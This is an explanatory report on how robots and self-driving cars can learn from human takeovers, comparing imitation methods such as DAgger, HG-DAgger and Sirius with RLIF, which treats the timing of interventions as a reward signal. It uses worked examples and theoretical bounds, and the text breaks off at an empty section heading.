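# Learning the Best Action from Human Feedback Instead of Imitating the Operator

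## What can a person's feedback teach a machine?

Many autonomous machines are supervised by a person who can take control. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a test car. A technician watches a robot arm pack boxes and steers it by remote control when it fumbles. Engineers record these interventions and use them to train the machine further, most often by imitation, where the machine learns to do what the person did in the same situation. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, give two reasons why teaching a machine while it works is appealing. Human guidance directs the learner to better behaviour that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error, and the lessons cover the situations that the learner itself gets into.

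When a person rescues the machine, the record includes their actions, which the machine can copy, as well as when they lost confidence, what happened to the machine afterwards and whether the job got done. A learning algorithm can use each of these on its own, and the choice strongly affects whether the machine ends up driving like its supervisor or has a chance of driving better.

### A car and its safety driver

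When a car drives itself along a motorway, its computer continually turns a description of the situation (camera images, speed, the positions of other vehicles) into an action. The action is an amount of steering and of throttle or brake. The rule that maps situations to actions is the *policy*, nowadays usually a neural network. The safety driver, who watches and can take control, is the *operator*. When the operator takes control from the car, that is a *takeover*, which papers usually call an intervention, and what the operator then does with the wheel and pedals is the *correction*.

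A *reward* is a number given to the learning system to rate a step or a result. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple scheme for robots that fold laundry and make espresso: −1 for every step, 0 for finishing successfully, and a large fixed negative number for finishing in failure. For the car, the rewards might be −1 for each second on the road and −1,000 for a collision. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy to collect as much total reward as possible by trying actions and adjusting to the results.

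The *value* of a situation is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from situation s,

where E means the average over everything that might happen and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Amin and colleagues leave γ out, so for them the value of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps still to go, with a heavy deduction for likely failure. The value of an *action*, written Q(s, a), is the same sum on the assumption that the machine takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

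A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In an invented example, a lorry has stopped 60 metres ahead, and the rest of the trip takes 300 seconds if nothing slows the car. Gentle braking adds ten seconds, so its value is −310. Holding speed in the hope that the lorry pulls away has a one-in-five chance of a collision, so its value is 0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × (−300) = −440. If the current policy brakes nine times in ten and holds speed once in ten, the value of the situation is −323. Gentle braking then has an advantage of +13 and holding speed one of −117. Moving into a clear lane to the left would add only one second, for a value of −301 and an advantage of +22, but this policy never does it. Advantage is relative to the current policy, so once the car changes lanes every time, gentle braking has a negative advantage in the same road situation.

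Nobody knows these numbers beforehand, so a second network, called a *critic*, learns to estimate them. Suppose its estimate for gentle braking is −310. The car brakes, receives a reward of −1 for the second that passes, and the critic's estimate for the new situation is −305. The reward and the new estimate add up to −306, so training moves the old estimate a little way from −310 towards −306. Over many thousands of such steps, a crash or a quick arrival comes to affect the estimates for the decisions that led to it. The update needs only a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, so the critic can learn from the operator's driving as well as from the car's own. Algorithms with this property are called *off-policy*.

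### Showing, correcting, judging, reporting

In a *demonstration*, a person performs the task from the start, and the situations and actions are recorded. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each situation. A correction also consists of a person's actions, but it begins in whatever situation the machine has reached, so it covers trouble that a good driver would never meet. Celemin and colleagues also include gentler corrections, such as "a bit less throttle", where the teacher knows the right direction but not the right amount. They call nearly all teaching of this kind *interactive imitation learning*. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean repeated cloning on situations the system itself reaches, with a person supplying the right action there.

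*Evaluative feedback* judges behaviour without showing a better alternative. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes it from corrective feedback, which concerns how to improve rather than how well the machine did. Evaluative feedback can be absolute (a thumbs-down for that merge) or relative (this drive was better than that one). People who rank two answers from a chatbot are giving the relative kind. Evaluative feedback takes little effort to give, but after a thumbs-down the learner still has to find out what would have been better. Celemin and colleagues also warn that one mistaken punishment can take many further signals to undo.

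COACH, a method in the survey by Celemin and colleagues, treats such judgements as advantages rather than rewards, because teachers grade against what the learner can currently do. A driving instructor praises a wobbly merge in the first week and complains about the same merge in the tenth. These judgements would contradict each other as rewards. But an advantage measures how much better an action is than the learner's current policy, so the same merge should score lower as the learner improves.

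An *outcome label* records how an attempt ended. Amin and colleagues count an espresso as a success if the robot completes every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee. Unlike evaluative feedback, an outcome label is based on a written criterion. The two overlap in practice, because human raters apply the criteria and have to decide what counts as a spill.

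### What one takeover supplies

In the lorry example, the car holds its speed. The driver waits, grabs the wheel, brakes hard, swings into the left lane and hands control back, and the car arrives forty seconds late. Researchers separate the decision to step in from the skill that follows it. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the person with a gate g, the probability of stepping in given the last few moments, and a policy π_h, which describes how the person acts after stepping in. The car's behaviour is then the blend g·π_h + (1 − g)·π, where π is the machine's policy. A driver can be good at deciding when to step in but poor at what follows, or the reverse.

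The moment of the takeover is evidence that something had gone wrong by then. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) labels the steps during which the driver left the car alone as good enough, even where the driver would have steered differently, and the last stretch before the takeover as bad. These labels constrain a score for each action, so that good-enough steps must fall on one side of a threshold and bad ones on the other. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead applies a simple penalty to the step before the takeover. Both methods depend on the driver paying attention. If the driver is looking at a phone, the lack of a takeover is not evidence that the car is driving well.

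What a takeover teaches also depends on why the person stepped in. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, and compared the moments when they took over with the moments when they did not. The quality of the robot's current action barely differed between the two, but takeovers tended to come after the estimated value of the situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall. People were reacting to a run of poor steps, so blaming the last one is partly a mistake. The study was small and simulated, and its measure of progress was a trained critic's estimate, but the finding fits the common experience of watching a learner driver. Timing may also hint at what the person is after. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that timing helped to identify a person's goal before the correction was complete, though it added little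 to identifying how the person wanted the task done.

Everybody uses the *actions*. They can be examples to clone, though a copied policy drifts into situations no example covers. They can also be marks of quality. Amin and colleagues label every corrective action as better than average, which they call reasonable if the experts always correct well. Or they can be hints about where to explore, as in Q-OIL, which gives the learner a bonus for the corrected steps and uses the task reward to determine whether they were good. Caution seems wise, because in the eight-person study the corrections scored worse than the same sort of task done by people from the start. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Braking was right at that moment, but a car that learns only to brake then has learned very little.

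The situations that a correction leads to are also useful, though less obviously. Each step of the driver's manoeuvre gives the critic a complete record of where the car was, what the driver did and where the car ended up. From the swerve, the critic can learn that the left lane was free and that the trip went on normally from there, even though the policy never tried that action. HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), stores corrective steps twice for a similar reason, once among the demonstrations and once with the robot's ordinary experience. The situations also show where a task is hard. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) observes that people tend to step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as a narrow insertion, and to hand back control once it is through. These records don't show what would have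 happened without the takeover, so if the driver prevented a crash, the critic has no data on it.

The *final result* becomes an outcome label, and the critic learns from it through the reward. But the car arrived because the driver saved it, and an engineer who sees only the result can mistake the driver's skill for the car's. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, argue that a run with a takeover should still count as assisted even if the machine finishes it alone. They say the log should keep the trigger, the action the policy proposed, the action the machine executed, each change of control and the outcome. They also recommend recording the purpose of the takeover, because pulling a robot arm back to protect it is a different lesson from showing it how to finish.

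### The other "human in the loop"

Engineers call much of this "human-in-the-loop" learning. In law and military policy, the same words refer to a rule about who authorises a decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) sets out the usual scale for weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, a person oversees the weapon and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs neither command nor oversight. A 2024 White House framework barred federal agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop the expression because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes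 steering, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance.

The European Union's AI Act is also concerned with authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. None of these rules requires the system to learn from being overruled. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this separation explicit by defining "human-in-the-loop" for systems in use and leaving aside human input during training.

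"Human in the loop" can mean someone with authority over a system or someone whose feedback trains it. A safety driver has authority over the car, but the system learns nothing from the driver's takeovers if nobody records them. Someone at a desk who ranks last month's video clips helps train the system but has no authority over any car. From here on, "human in the loop" means someone whose feedback trains the system, unless the context indicates the other sense.

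### Best for what?

An action is *optimal* only with respect to a stated objective. In the invented example, moving left was optimal for a reward that penalized time and collisions. If the reward had also penalized alarming the passengers, gentle braking might have been optimal instead. Celemin and colleagues point out that in this field the true objective often exists only in the teacher's mind. The learner works on a substitute computed from the feedback, on the assumption that doing well on the substitute means doing well on the true objective. An objective can come from three places.

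One kind of feedback is a *task measure*, such as seconds taken, collisions, or espressos served. It doesn't depend on the operator's skill, so a system trained on it can discover a manoeuvre the operator never showed, but it covers only what somebody thought to measure.

Feedback can also teach a machine the *operator's judgement*. The system tries to earn approval or, as in the work of Luo and colleagues and of Spencer and colleagues, to drive so that the operator sees no need to step in. A clumsy driver can still be a good judge of driving, so the system may again learn to drive better than the operator, though its improvement is limited by what the operator can notice.

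The last is an *inference about what the operator wants*. The system treats feedback as evidence about a hidden reward and tries to work out what that reward is. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses one formula for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and even switching a robot off. It treats each as a choice among options and assumes that people choose an option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its reward). With the off switch, the person chooses between letting the robot carry on and having it stop where it is. If stopping is worth 2 more than carrying on and β is 1, the person presses the switch with a probability of about 88 per cent. The system can use the same formula to infer the reward from the choice, so a press makes hypotheses under which stopping was the better option more likely. The number β represents how reliable the person is. At zero, choices are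 random and give no information about the reward. The accuracy of the inferred reward therefore depends on how well the formula describes human error.

The three can disagree about the same takeover, and in the lorry example each can favour something the driver did not do. The task measure favours moving left early at full speed. A nervous driver's judgement may favour slowing to a crawl 200 metres out, because that keeps the driver's hands off the wheel. If the driver was really worried about a passenger with a bad back, the inferred objective favours long, soft braking.

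The word "suboptimal" needs the same care. When Teegavarapu and colleagues call people's corrections suboptimal, they mean according to the estimates of a reference policy trained on task success. They also found that the finished robot policy often preferred different actions from the person in the same situation, largely because the two had settled on different ways of doing the job, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The person's grasp was the worse choice for that robot by the task measure, but it may have been fine by the person's own standards.

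## Why does copying corrections tend to reproduce the operator?

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what the person did, and the training score measures nothing else. Suppose a driver comes up behind the stopped lorry ten times, braking gently eight times and moving into the left lane twice. The usual score, the *log loss*, adds log(1/p) for every recorded action, where p is the probability the policy gave to that action. The total is lowest when the policy brakes with probability 0.8 and moves left with probability 0.2, as the driver did. Braking loses ten seconds and moving left loses one, so the driver and a perfect clone both lose 8.2 seconds on average. A policy that always moved left would lose only one second, but its log loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to braking, which the driver did eight times.

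That calculation doesn't include arrival times. Researchers who study imitation build the same limit into their definitions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress that their "expert" is an arbitrary policy, which they do not assume to be optimal, and they grade the learner by how far it falls short of that policy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes the hope that the learner will outperform the expert as a common confusion, since the learner is not in general meant to find better solutions. It can be faster, though. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a network that copies a slow planning program can make similar decisions without the heavy computation. But flawed demonstrations still limit the quality of its decisions, even if it copies them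 perfectly.

### One per cent error over a hundred steps

In practice, a machine copies an operator imperfectly, and its small errors can compound because each action changes its next input. A car that drifts half a metre towards the verge is in a situation that a good driver's records don't contain, so its next prediction is less reliable and it may drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a number on this. Let a task last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the total cost that policy π can expect, and π* for the person's policy. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the person, averaged over the situations that *the person* meets. Then, for cloning,

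J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T appears because the learner can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and the other because a single mistake can spoil every remaining step. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the extra cost can be as much as 100² × 0.01 = 100. No run can cost more than 100, so the formula gives no useful guarantee in this case.

The worst case is possible. An average error of 1 per cent over 100 steps amounts to one mistake per run. If that mistake always comes at the first step and nobody can undo it, the whole run is lost every time. If the errors are spread evenly over the run and any error ruins everything after it, about 37 of the 100 steps are lost on average.

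In interactive imitation learning, ε becomes the rate of disagreement in the situations that *the learner* meets. One more quantity matters, which Ross and colleagues call u. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person were to drive from the next step onwards. The bound is then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof compares a series of 100-step runs. The person drives all of the first run, the learner takes step 1 in the second, steps 1 and 2 in the third, and so on until the learner drives all 100 steps. Each swap changes who chooses one action. On average, the learner and the person disagree about that action 1 per cent of the time, and a disagreement adds at most u to the total cost. With u = 1, the total extra cost is at most 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.

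So the comparison is 100 against 1 only if mistakes are easy to repair. A driver who took the wheel could steer back from a drift of half a metre but could not undo hitting the lorry. In the worst case u is as large as T, the interactive bound is also 100, and the person's extra work gives no better guarantee. The two error rates are also measured in different situations. A policy that errs 1 per cent of the time in the situations a good driver gets into may err far more often in those its own mistakes create, and the interaction is meant to bring the rate down to 1 per cent there.

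Both formulas are upper bounds that start from J(π*), the cost of the operator's own behaviour. Suppose the operator's driving has a cost of 30 and the best possible driving has a cost of 5. In the favourable case, the interactive guarantee is a cost of 31 or less, regardless of the best possible cost. An imperfect copy may happen to do better than 30, but its cost approaches 30 as its error rate goes to zero.

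### Newer theory

The contrast between squared and linear growth has weakened since 2010. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed for cloning with the log loss can also grow in proportion to the length of the task, rather than to its square. They assume that one policy serves for every step and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. They also showed that, under those conditions, an interactive method can't do better in general when measured by the number of complete runs the expert labels.

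Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that this is the wrong thing to count, because a person can label single moments. Let C be the cost of one live label relative to one ordinary recorded step. Their guarantee for interaction is better than the one for cloning when C is well below R/μ, where R is the most a whole run can score and μ corresponds to u. If a run can score 100 and one mistake loses at most 1, live labels are worth using unless they cost something like a hundred times as much as recorded ones. On several simulated walking and running tasks, their interactive method matched or beat cloning with half the labels. The expert in these tests was a trained network, which doesn't get tired or annoyed, so the value of C for a real safety driver is still a guess.

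The results for plain cloning are worse when actions are continuous, as in steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth and predictable, if the learned policy is of a similarly simple kind. If the system may be unstable, no method without interaction can avoid this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this result as a reason to change how engineers collect data and how many actions a policy commits to at once, rather than to look for a better way to fit the same records.

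All of this work concerns how cheaply and reliably a learner can get close to the expert. None of it moves the target.

### Three ways to copy a correction

The interactive bound comes with an algorithm called *DAgger* (dataset aggregation). The person first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to imitate them. Then the policy runs, and the person gives the action they would have taken in each situation it encounters. These pairs are added to the earlier data, a new policy trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the person may also take some of the actions, so that a poor initial policy doesn't fill the dataset with useless situations.

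Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A human player showed a simple controller how to steer. Under plain cloning, more laps brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely included recoveries from the edge. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after fifteen rounds of about a thousand examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a near-optimal planning program. It always jumped over obstacles from well back, so a cloned Mario got stuck pressed up against them. DAgger put Mario in that position during training and recorded what the planner would do there. The best version covered about 3,030 units of stages that average 4,200 to 4,300.

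DAgger is harder to use with a human expert than with a planning program, because people struggle to steer when their actions don't reliably control the car. In DAgger's plainest form, the human turns a wheel that has no effect. In the mixed form, control switches between human and machine from moment to moment, which feels like a lag in the steering and leads people to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to take over. The car drives until the human thinks it has left safe territory, and the human then keeps control until it is safe again. Only these recovery actions go into the training set. This is very close to an ordinary takeover by a safety driver.

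Kelly and colleagues tested three methods on a real car weaving between simulated parked vehicles. All three started from the same 10,000 examples of human driving and then had five more rounds of training. Over the first 5,000 samples of the test, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. Kelly and colleagues warn that these numbers are too small to establish much. They also report that HG-DAgger's steering was 21 per cent closer to the human's than DAgger's, and count this as an advantage. It is one given the aim of the training, which uses recoveries to bring the car back to the path the human demonstrated at the start. A car that had found a better path would have scored worse on this measure.

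Weighted cloning goes a step further and treats some of the records as more valuable than others. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius for robot arms that work under supervision. It sorts every recorded step into one of four classes and sets how much each class counts in training:

| Class of step | Share of an invented set of 10,000 steps | Share after weighting | Weight per step |
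|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 robot actions before each takeover | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 67% | 30% | about 0.45 |

The weight is the desired share divided by the actual share. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time. When Liu and colleagues varied the share of takeovers, performance peaked at 50 per cent. They suggest that a lower share makes too little use of the corrections and a higher one leaves too little variety.

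Sirius raised success rates over the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real robots that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method, with 32 trials each and a single operator per task. The operator also had to step in less as the rounds went on.

Sirius is less limited to the operator than plain cloning because it also trains on the robot's own uninterrupted actions, so the robot can keep a decent way of doing something it already had. But Sirius weights each step by who acted and when, never by how well the action worked, so a clumsy takeover counts five times as much as a good demonstration. Learning from results isn't automatically better, though. Liu and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning method on the same records, with rewards for success, and it did worse. They explain that the operator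 always rescued the task, so the records held only successful runs, which gave the critic very little to compare.

### How good are real corrections?

A machine that copies takeovers can perform only as well as the takeovers, whose quality may differ from that of the person's ordinary work. The eight-person study by Teegavarapu and colleagues is the most direct evidence on this. Its 24 runs, one for each person and task, produced about 2,000 attempts and about 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of those. All eight already knew how to operate a robot remotely. In this study they used a hand controller that could move the gripper in three directions and open or close it.

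To grade the actions, the researchers first trained a reference policy and critic for each task by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for finishing. With such a reward, the value of an action depends on how many steps remain until the goal, so the critic's estimates convert into step counts. The score of an action is

(steps to the goal after this action) ÷ (steps to the goal after the reference policy's action).

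If the job would take 10 more steps after the reference action and 20 after the person's action, the person scores 2. A score of 1 means the person's action is as good as the reference. People's corrections averaged 3.16, which is worse than the 1.91 average for human demonstrations.

They also measured how much closer to the goal the robot got per step of human control over each whole takeover. In 83 per cent of takeovers, it got closer more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30 per cent it ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. The human action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

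These numbers probably understate how well people did. The score counts only time to the goal, so it penalizes an operator who backs the arm out of a jam to avoid breaking something, even when that is the right thing to do. The critic is also an estimate, and it may undervalue a way of grasping that its own policy seldom tried. The clumsy controller probably hurt performance too. Still, the gap between corrections and demonstrations appeared for all eight participants, and it has an ordinary explanation. Someone demonstrating a task starts with a plan, while someone taking over has to work out where the arm is and what it was doing, then start from a position they would never have chosen.

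Since people mostly stepped in after progress had stalled, the researchers also tried to predict takeovers. On held-out data, a simple rule based on recent progress caught 61 per cent of takeover steps, while a rule based on how bad the current action was caught 45 per cent. But fewer than one in five of the progress rule's alarms matched a real takeover. So stalled progress predicts takeovers better than a single bad action does, and much of why people step in remains unexplained.

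Copying also causes problems when the person's strategy differs from the robot's, as with the left-hand and right-hand grasps in this study. A policy that has settled on the right-hand grasp and then imitates left-hand corrections learns a mixture of the two, and if it outputs a single average position, it reaches for the middle.

In a separate simulation, the same team varied the corrector's skill. With a flawless artificial corrector, imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive with the other methods. Their performance fell as the corrector became less skilled, while the team's own method, which uses corrections to guide exploration, declined less. This fits the theory that copying works well when the corrector is excellent.

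### When a copy beats its teachers

An exception to the limit comes from how a policy uses what it has learned. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) first proves the limit in a simple setting, where several experts label the same situations in equal shares and the learner imitates them perfectly. The learner then behaves like the average of the experts, so it can't outperform the best one.

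A policy can, however, pick its most probable action every time instead of sampling from the probabilities it learned. In language models, the *temperature* controls this. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its learned probabilities, and close to 0 it nearly always takes the top choice. If an operator picks the right action 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slips at random, an exact copy is also right 80 per cent of the time. A copy that always takes the operator's most common action is right every time, because no single slip is as common as the correct choice.

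Pooling several people works in a similar way. Suppose two operators face situations with four possible actions. Each is perfect in half of the situations and guesses in the other half, so each is right 62.5 per cent of the time. In any situation, one of them always picks the right action and the other picks it a quarter of the time, so pooling their choices gives the right action a probability of 0.625 and each wrong one 0.125. A copy that samples from these probabilities is also right 62.5 per cent of the time, while a copy that takes the most probable action is always right.

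Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained language-model-style networks on Lichess games between players rated below a cut-off, without giving the networks the rules or any ratings. They measured each network's rating in 300 games against a chess engine. At a temperature near zero, the networks with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, which is a large gain for the first. Most of that gain seems to come from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which is consistent with the network avoiding blunders.

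The network with a rating cut-off of 1500 did not play above 1500. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the stronger players' moves were less varied, and they did find less variety in that group's common positions. They write that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. They add that the effect does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, because it only removes errors, and not those that everybody shares.

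In the lorry example, the driver brakes eight times out of ten and moves left twice, although moving left is better. A copy that always takes the most common action will always brake, losing ten seconds each time, while the driver loses 8.2 on average. Taking the most common action helps only where the person's usual action is good, and otherwise it strengthens a bad habit. It should therefore help most with tired or distracted operators, whose mistakes vary from day to day, and with fleets that have many supervisors who are good at different things. It helps much less when copying a single operator with a settled way of driving.

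To learn more than its teachers know, a learner needs information they didn't provide. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) has the learner seek out unfamiliar situations, including ones the demonstrations don't cover, and reports scores above the expert's in Atari games and simulated robot control.

The best-known case is the board game Go. In the original AlphaGo, which Silver (2016) describes, a network first learned to predict the moves of expert players. It then played against itself and adjusted to the results, with the stated goal of winning games "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves, learned only from self-play, and beat the earlier champion-defeating version 100 games to 0. The match doesn't isolate the effect of imitation,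 because the earlier program had also trained on its own games. Go is also unusually well suited to learning without imitation, since the rules determine who won and a program can lose any number of games without hurting anyone.

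## Can the moment of a takeover teach more than the correction?

Unlike Go, driving has no complete written scoring rule. RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, gets its score from the operator's decisions to take over, so it depends on how well the operator judges when the driving has gone wrong.

### How RLIF learns

Training starts from a few demonstrations, in which every step carries a reward of 0. It then repeats three steps.

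1. The policy acts while the operator watches. The operator can take over at any point, act for a few steps and hand control back.
2. The computer stores every step, whether the policy or the operator took it. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0.
3. An off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm trains the critic and the policy on everything stored so far.

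Only takeovers change the score, so an action's value is the negative of the number of takeovers expected after it, with later ones counting for less. Luo and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so an action 50 steps before a penalized step has a value of −0.99⁵⁰, or about −0.6, if no other takeover follows. The operator's corrective actions get no extra credit for coming from the operator and serve only as more data on where actions lead.

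### Easing off or braking hard

Suppose a car is 250 metres from stationary traffic. Easing off the throttle now carries a penalty of 1 for lost time. Keeping speed carries no penalty at first, but five seconds later the driver takes over and brakes hard, which carries a penalty of 10 for discomfort and risk. Neither of the methods below is given these penalties.

HG-DAgger clones the driver's recoveries, so it adds the hard braking close to the traffic to its dataset. It learns nothing new about the 250-metre mark, because the driver did not take over there. The trained car copies the correction perfectly, keeping its speed and then braking hard by itself, for a cost of 10.

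RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the last step before the takeover. If the car makes ten decisions a second, the critic carries this penalty back over about 50 steps, so keeping speed at 250 metres has a value of about −0.6. Easing off leads to no takeover and has a value of 0, so the car learns to ease off. The car has to try easing off to learn this, so the algorithm varies its actions during training.

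Spencer and colleagues prove that the weakness of copying is general. In their smallest example, a wrong first turn leads to a bad situation where the operator always takes over and shows the way out. A policy that takes the wrong turn and then copies the operator's way out has no copying error, yet it causes a takeover on every run.

Now suppose the driver is nervous. The car is behind a slow lorry, and it loses 1 by changing lanes and 20 by staying behind. Every lane change is safe, but the driver takes over in one out of ten, and never while the car stays behind the lorry. Ignoring the discount, changing lanes has a value of −0.1 and staying has a value of 0, so the car learns to stay and loses 20 each time. RLIF's reward contains nothing for arriving sooner, so even a small excess of needless takeovers outweighs any amount of lost time. If the driver also got impatient and took over on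 one in five trips behind the lorry, the value of staying would fall to −0.2 and the car would learn to change lanes.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) report a similar effect in a driving simulator in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. People usually rescued the car by slowing it down, and the trained cars drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. The method also learns from the driver's actions, so the cars may have picked up this caution more from the slowing itself than from the timing of the takeovers.

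### How well it worked

Luo and colleagues did most of their tests with simulated operators. Each operator used a policy of a chosen skill level to make corrections and a separate critic to decide when to step in. If the critic scored the operator's action clearly higher than the robot's, the operator took over with 95 per cent probability, and otherwise with 5 per cent probability.

In one task, a robot hand with 24 joints turns a pen to a target position. The scores below are percentages of a reference expert's score.

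| Operator's skill | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| About 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 | 36 |
| About 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |

With the weakest operator, RLIF scored more than twice as high as HG-DAgger, and the advantage disappeared when takeovers were timed at random, so the timing carried information that the corrections did not. RLIF's gain over using no operator is less clear, because plain cloning, with no takeovers, scored 54 on the same task, and the results for both methods varied by roughly 15 points between runs. HG-DAgger and DAgger did worse than cloning, so a bad operator's corrections seem to have undone some of what the policy learned from the demonstrations.

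The differences were larger on a simulated walking task, where RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger 12 with an operator at about 20 per cent. On a hopping task, though, RLIF scored 104 with an operator at 40 per cent even when the takeovers were random. One likely reason is that the demonstrations contain no penalties, so behaviour close to them looks safe even when the penalties are noise. Some of RLIF's success may therefore come from the demonstrations.

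The quality of the judgement mattered a great deal. On the walking task, the 20 per cent operator's score was 103 with a critic trained to expert level, 67 with a middling critic and 34 with a poor one. An expert operator with a poor critic averaged 79, but with very large variation. The score of 103 therefore depended on giving a clumsy operator an expert's judgement. Real people have no such critic, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that they tend to react more to stalled progress than to a single bad action.

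Luo and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with an expert user, who took over by touching a 3D mouse. The arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using only camera images, in attempts of at most five seconds. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, it reached a 100 per cent success rate in about 20 minutes, including resets and pauses. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95 per cent after seven rounds, without anyone having to write a reward, which is hard to do for that task. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. RLIF did less well in later tests with real users.

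### What the theorem guarantees

Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V_op that of the operator's own way of acting, and V_judge that of the policy the operator has in mind when judging the robot. The theorem is

V* − V(RLIF) ≤ min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_op) + δε/(1 − γ).

Here δ is how much worse an action must be before the operator steps in. The error rate ε is how often the learned policy departs from the operator's action or from the judge's, whichever is more frequent. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count, which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The corresponding result for DAgger has only the operator's skill in it:

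V* − V(DAgger) ≤ V* − V_op + δε/(1 − γ).

Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the judge's policy 90 and the operator's 60, with δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4. The error term is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. RLIF loses at most 10 + 20 = 30, and DAgger at most 40 + 20 = 60. RLIF's guarantee depends on the better of the operator's skill and judgement.

The theorem assumes that the operator is more likely than not to step in when an action is worse by more than δ, and correspondingly unlikely to do so otherwise. It also assumes that the learning algorithm finds a policy with the best possible takeover score, and that neither the operator's own way of acting nor the judge's policy provokes takeovers. The last assumption fits poorly with a clumsy operator who has good judgement, since they would probably object to a robot that drove as they do.

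The proof also limits how much we can learn from the theorem about such people. It places the learned policy's value within one error term of both V_judge and V_op, so those two values, and therefore the two guarantees, can differ by at most two error terms, or 40 in the example. A wide gap between skill and judgement thus requires a large error term, which weakens both guarantees.

The two formulas are upper limits on the loss, so they don't support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. In the example, RLIF could lose 25 and DAgger 10 within these limits. A toy problem with one situation and two actions shows that the losses can equal the limits, so no tighter formulas can hold in general, but it doesn't show which method does better on a given task. The DAgger formula also describes a policy that maximizes the takeover reward by the operator's own standard,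 which is not quite the same as one trained by cloning. In the tests, RLIF did not always score highest. On the walking task with the best operator, a version of HG-DAgger with frequent random takeovers scored 113 and RLIF scored 109, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Which steps deserve the blame

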